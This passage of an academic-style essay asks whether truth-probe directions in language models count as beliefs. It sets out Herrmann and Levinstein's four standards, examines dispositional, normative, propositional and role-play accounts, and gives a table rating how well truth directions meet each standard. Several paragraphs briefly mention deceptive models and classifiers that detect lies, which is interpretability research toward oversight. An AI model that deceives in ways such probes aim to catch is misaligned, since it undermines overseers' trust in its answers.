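They don't conclude that models have beliefs. In some evolutionary models, organisms gain nothing from accurate beliefs, and in others they do better without any beliefs. Whether tracking the truth helps a model predict text is therefore an empirical question. It clearly helped in the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, but it seems to help much less with ordinary text.

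The reply also leaves part of the criticism unanswered. A model might track something that correlates with truth without having any picture of the world that could be right or wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann think settling whether a model has such a picture requires finding out which hidden variables it uses to predict text.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

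**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model had a good chance to learn, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since misleading training text could make a false belief reasonable. But it is hard to say what a model trained on most of the internet should reasonably conclude.

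Researchers can measure a representation's accuracy on settled facts. For degrees of belief, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A credence of 0.8 in a true claim scores 0.04. Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest describing a game of chance to the model. If an urn holds six yellow and four purple balls, the representation should give "The ball drawn is purple" a value of 0.4.

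A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects belief, because other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on settled facts. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements in a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37 to 41% on negated ones. Adding the affirmative facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

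**Coherence** requires the represented beliefs to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". Theories of rational belief have similar requirements. Coherence also matters in practice, because we couldn't say what the model believed if the represented truth value changed with the wording. We can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

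A representation can be perfectly coherent without being a belief. Suppose ten people have consistent opinions about two claims. Four accept both, three accept only that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, two accept only that lightning can strike the same place twice, and one rejects both. A model represents each sentence by the share of these people who accept it:

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
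| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | 0.7 |
| The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. | 0.3 |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice. | 0.6 |
| Both the Great Wall and the lightning claim are true. | 0.4 |
| At least one of the two claims is true. | 0.9 |

These values obey the rules of probability. The first two add up to 1, and 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.9. The same would hold for any group of consistent people and any number of claims. But the values describe public opinion, and the model might represent the claim about the Great Wall as false elsewhere in its activations. Coherence tests do rule out some alternatives, such as a representation of whether most people accept a sentence. That representation would fail because majorities accept each claim separately but only four people accept both.

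Levinstein and Herrmann saw a cruder version of this problem when they trained CCS probes on statements and their negations. At layer 56 of LLaMA, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones. The probe was almost perfectly coherent on these pairs, but it had mostly learned to detect negation, and its accuracy was 57%.

**Uniformity** requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A direction that pointed towards truth for cities and away from it for numbers would not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because we want to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers we don't know, using a method developed on questions whose answers we do know. Tests of transfer measure how well a method carries over from one subject to another.

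What counts as uniform depends on the methods available. If the truth of compound sentences always became readable a few layers later than that of simple ones, a method that chose the layer by sentence type could still be uniform. But uniformity isn't enough to make a representation a belief, since a representation of how familiar a sentence sounds could work equally well on every subject.

**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it determines its output. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe can similarly extract accurate predictions that don't affect what the model does.

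The natural test of whether a representation is a belief is to change it and observe the output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend something else. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. Changing the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely to follow and "are" less likely. But an honest model and a deceptive one would give different answers, even though true beliefs would help both. An effect on the output is also not enough to show that a representation is a belief, because a direction that only makes the word "Yes" more likely would also affect the output.

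### Other accounts of belief

Different accounts of belief can give different results for the same model, such as the one Sturgeon and colleagues trained to speak as historical characters. After Open Character Training, it defended most of the falsehoods its character would have accepted, but a truth probe scored those falsehoods only slightly higher than before. If the probe reads the right representation, the four standards imply that the model mostly doesn't believe these claims.

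On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to speak and act as if it were true, whatever happens inside the believer. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a version by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which the behavioural part of believing a claim is consistently asserting it, or statements that agree with it, when asked. By that measure, the model trained to speak as Darwin at least partly believes in the aether.

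The evidence for a dispositional belief is consistent behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They counted a model that said yes to the first two questions as coherent if it also said yes to the third. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score, so this measure needs to be read alongside accuracy, which they also report. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also tests whether answers stay consistent across related questions, and reports that larger models passed its consistency checks more often.

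Decisions are a better test of belief than answers alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its decisions in new situations, including screening for kidney disease and playing the deception game Werewolf. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models partly because behaviour offered little evidence. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not value it. This objection is weaker now that models also act as agents and make choices with consequences.

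Hofweber and colleagues give a normative account, in which a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. If you aren't a chef, believing that you are one is a mistake, but imagining it is not. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state serves its purpose if it improves the predictions, even if it misrepresents the world. They therefore argue that such models generally lack beliefs, even if they contain accurate representations of the world. Rewarding truthful answers, connecting the model to a camera, or choosing its training text for truthfulness could make truth part of the purpose of its states.

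The relevant evidence is therefore how and why developers trained the model, which a probe cannot reveal. Training a model to sound like Darwin would hardly make it believe his mistakes, since the training rewards staying in character. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward only what the raters believe is true.

Their account implies that the same pattern of activation could be a belief in a post-trained model but not in its base model, since Du and colleagues found nearly the same truth direction in both. This is coherent, because a pattern can acquire a new function without changing its form. But it means that knowing whether a pattern counts as a belief may be of little help in predicting what the model will do.

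For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues measure credence from answers to "Is it the case that *p*?":

credence in *p* = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Here *a* is the total probability of replies that agree and *d* that of replies that disagree. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The method's developers acknowledge that it doesn't work for a model that lies. A truth probe would be most useful in those cases.

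Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a truth score is not enough, because a proposition can be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition. For example, a model that believes lenders often reject a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's attitudes over time. A log might include the goal of winning a chess game and a judgment, with credence 0.8, that a certain move will win it.

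A truth probe can supply only a small part of such a log. It scores a sentence that someone has chosen, so it doesn't identify which propositions the model is using, and it doesn't cover goals. In the Darwin case, the log might list the aether as a supposition or a pretence. Chalmers looks for both information and use as evidence of an attitude. The state should correlate with what it represents, and changing it should affect behaviour accordingly. A wrong answer that stays the same across prompts suggests a false belief, while answers that vary with the prompt suggest no stable belief. Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, in the sense that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

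Finally, it may be that only a simulated character believes anything. Ward and colleagues report that Shanahan and others describe language models as playing roles and generating a range of characters. In the strictest version of this view, when a model plays Darwin, the character believes in the aether and the model has no belief about it. The best evidence for this version would be beliefs that last only as long as the character does, with no separate judgment that persists when the character changes.

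The evidence on this is mixed. Ward and colleagues found that a model's truthfulness stayed constant over a conversation in some settings but matched that of its earlier answers in others. Prompting a model to play a character barely changed the scores of truth probes, but some long conversations reversed them. A defender of the view could say that any stable signal belongs to the assistant character that developers create in post-training. However, base models have a similar truth direction before post-training, though they might still be simulating the text's author.

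### How truth directions measure up

| Standard | Verdict | Main evidence | Largely untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | met for simple, well-known facts | Marks and Tegmark; *Truth is Universal* | common misconceptions; games of chance |
| Coherence | partly met: good with "not", "and" and "or", worse with unusual wording | *Truth is Universal*; Bao and colleagues; *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* | whether scores for related statements obey the rules of probability |
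| Uniformity | partly met: good across simple facts, unreliable across tasks and conversations | Liu and colleagues; Ying and colleagues; Poulis and colleagues; Lampinen and colleagues | distant languages, without retraining or rotation |
| Use | partly met: strong effects on true-or-false labels, mixed effects elsewhere | Marks and Tegmark; Ying and colleagues | practical choices, such as whether to take an umbrella |

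*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) judges its own truth classifiers more leniently, saying they meet the accuracy and use criteria and partly meet coherence. As evidence, it cites classifiers that stayed stable when models answered deceptively and that detected lies. These results suggest that the signal is separate from the model's answer, but they don't establish use, which requires that changing the signal changes what the model does.

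Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a single representation, but the results in the table come from different directions, layers and models. This matters most for the uniformity and use standards. Ying and colleagues' steering results suggest that the direction that best meets the uniformity standard may not be the one the model uses. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for a model that tracks truth with different representations for different subjects. They would say that such a model has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief for a probe to find.
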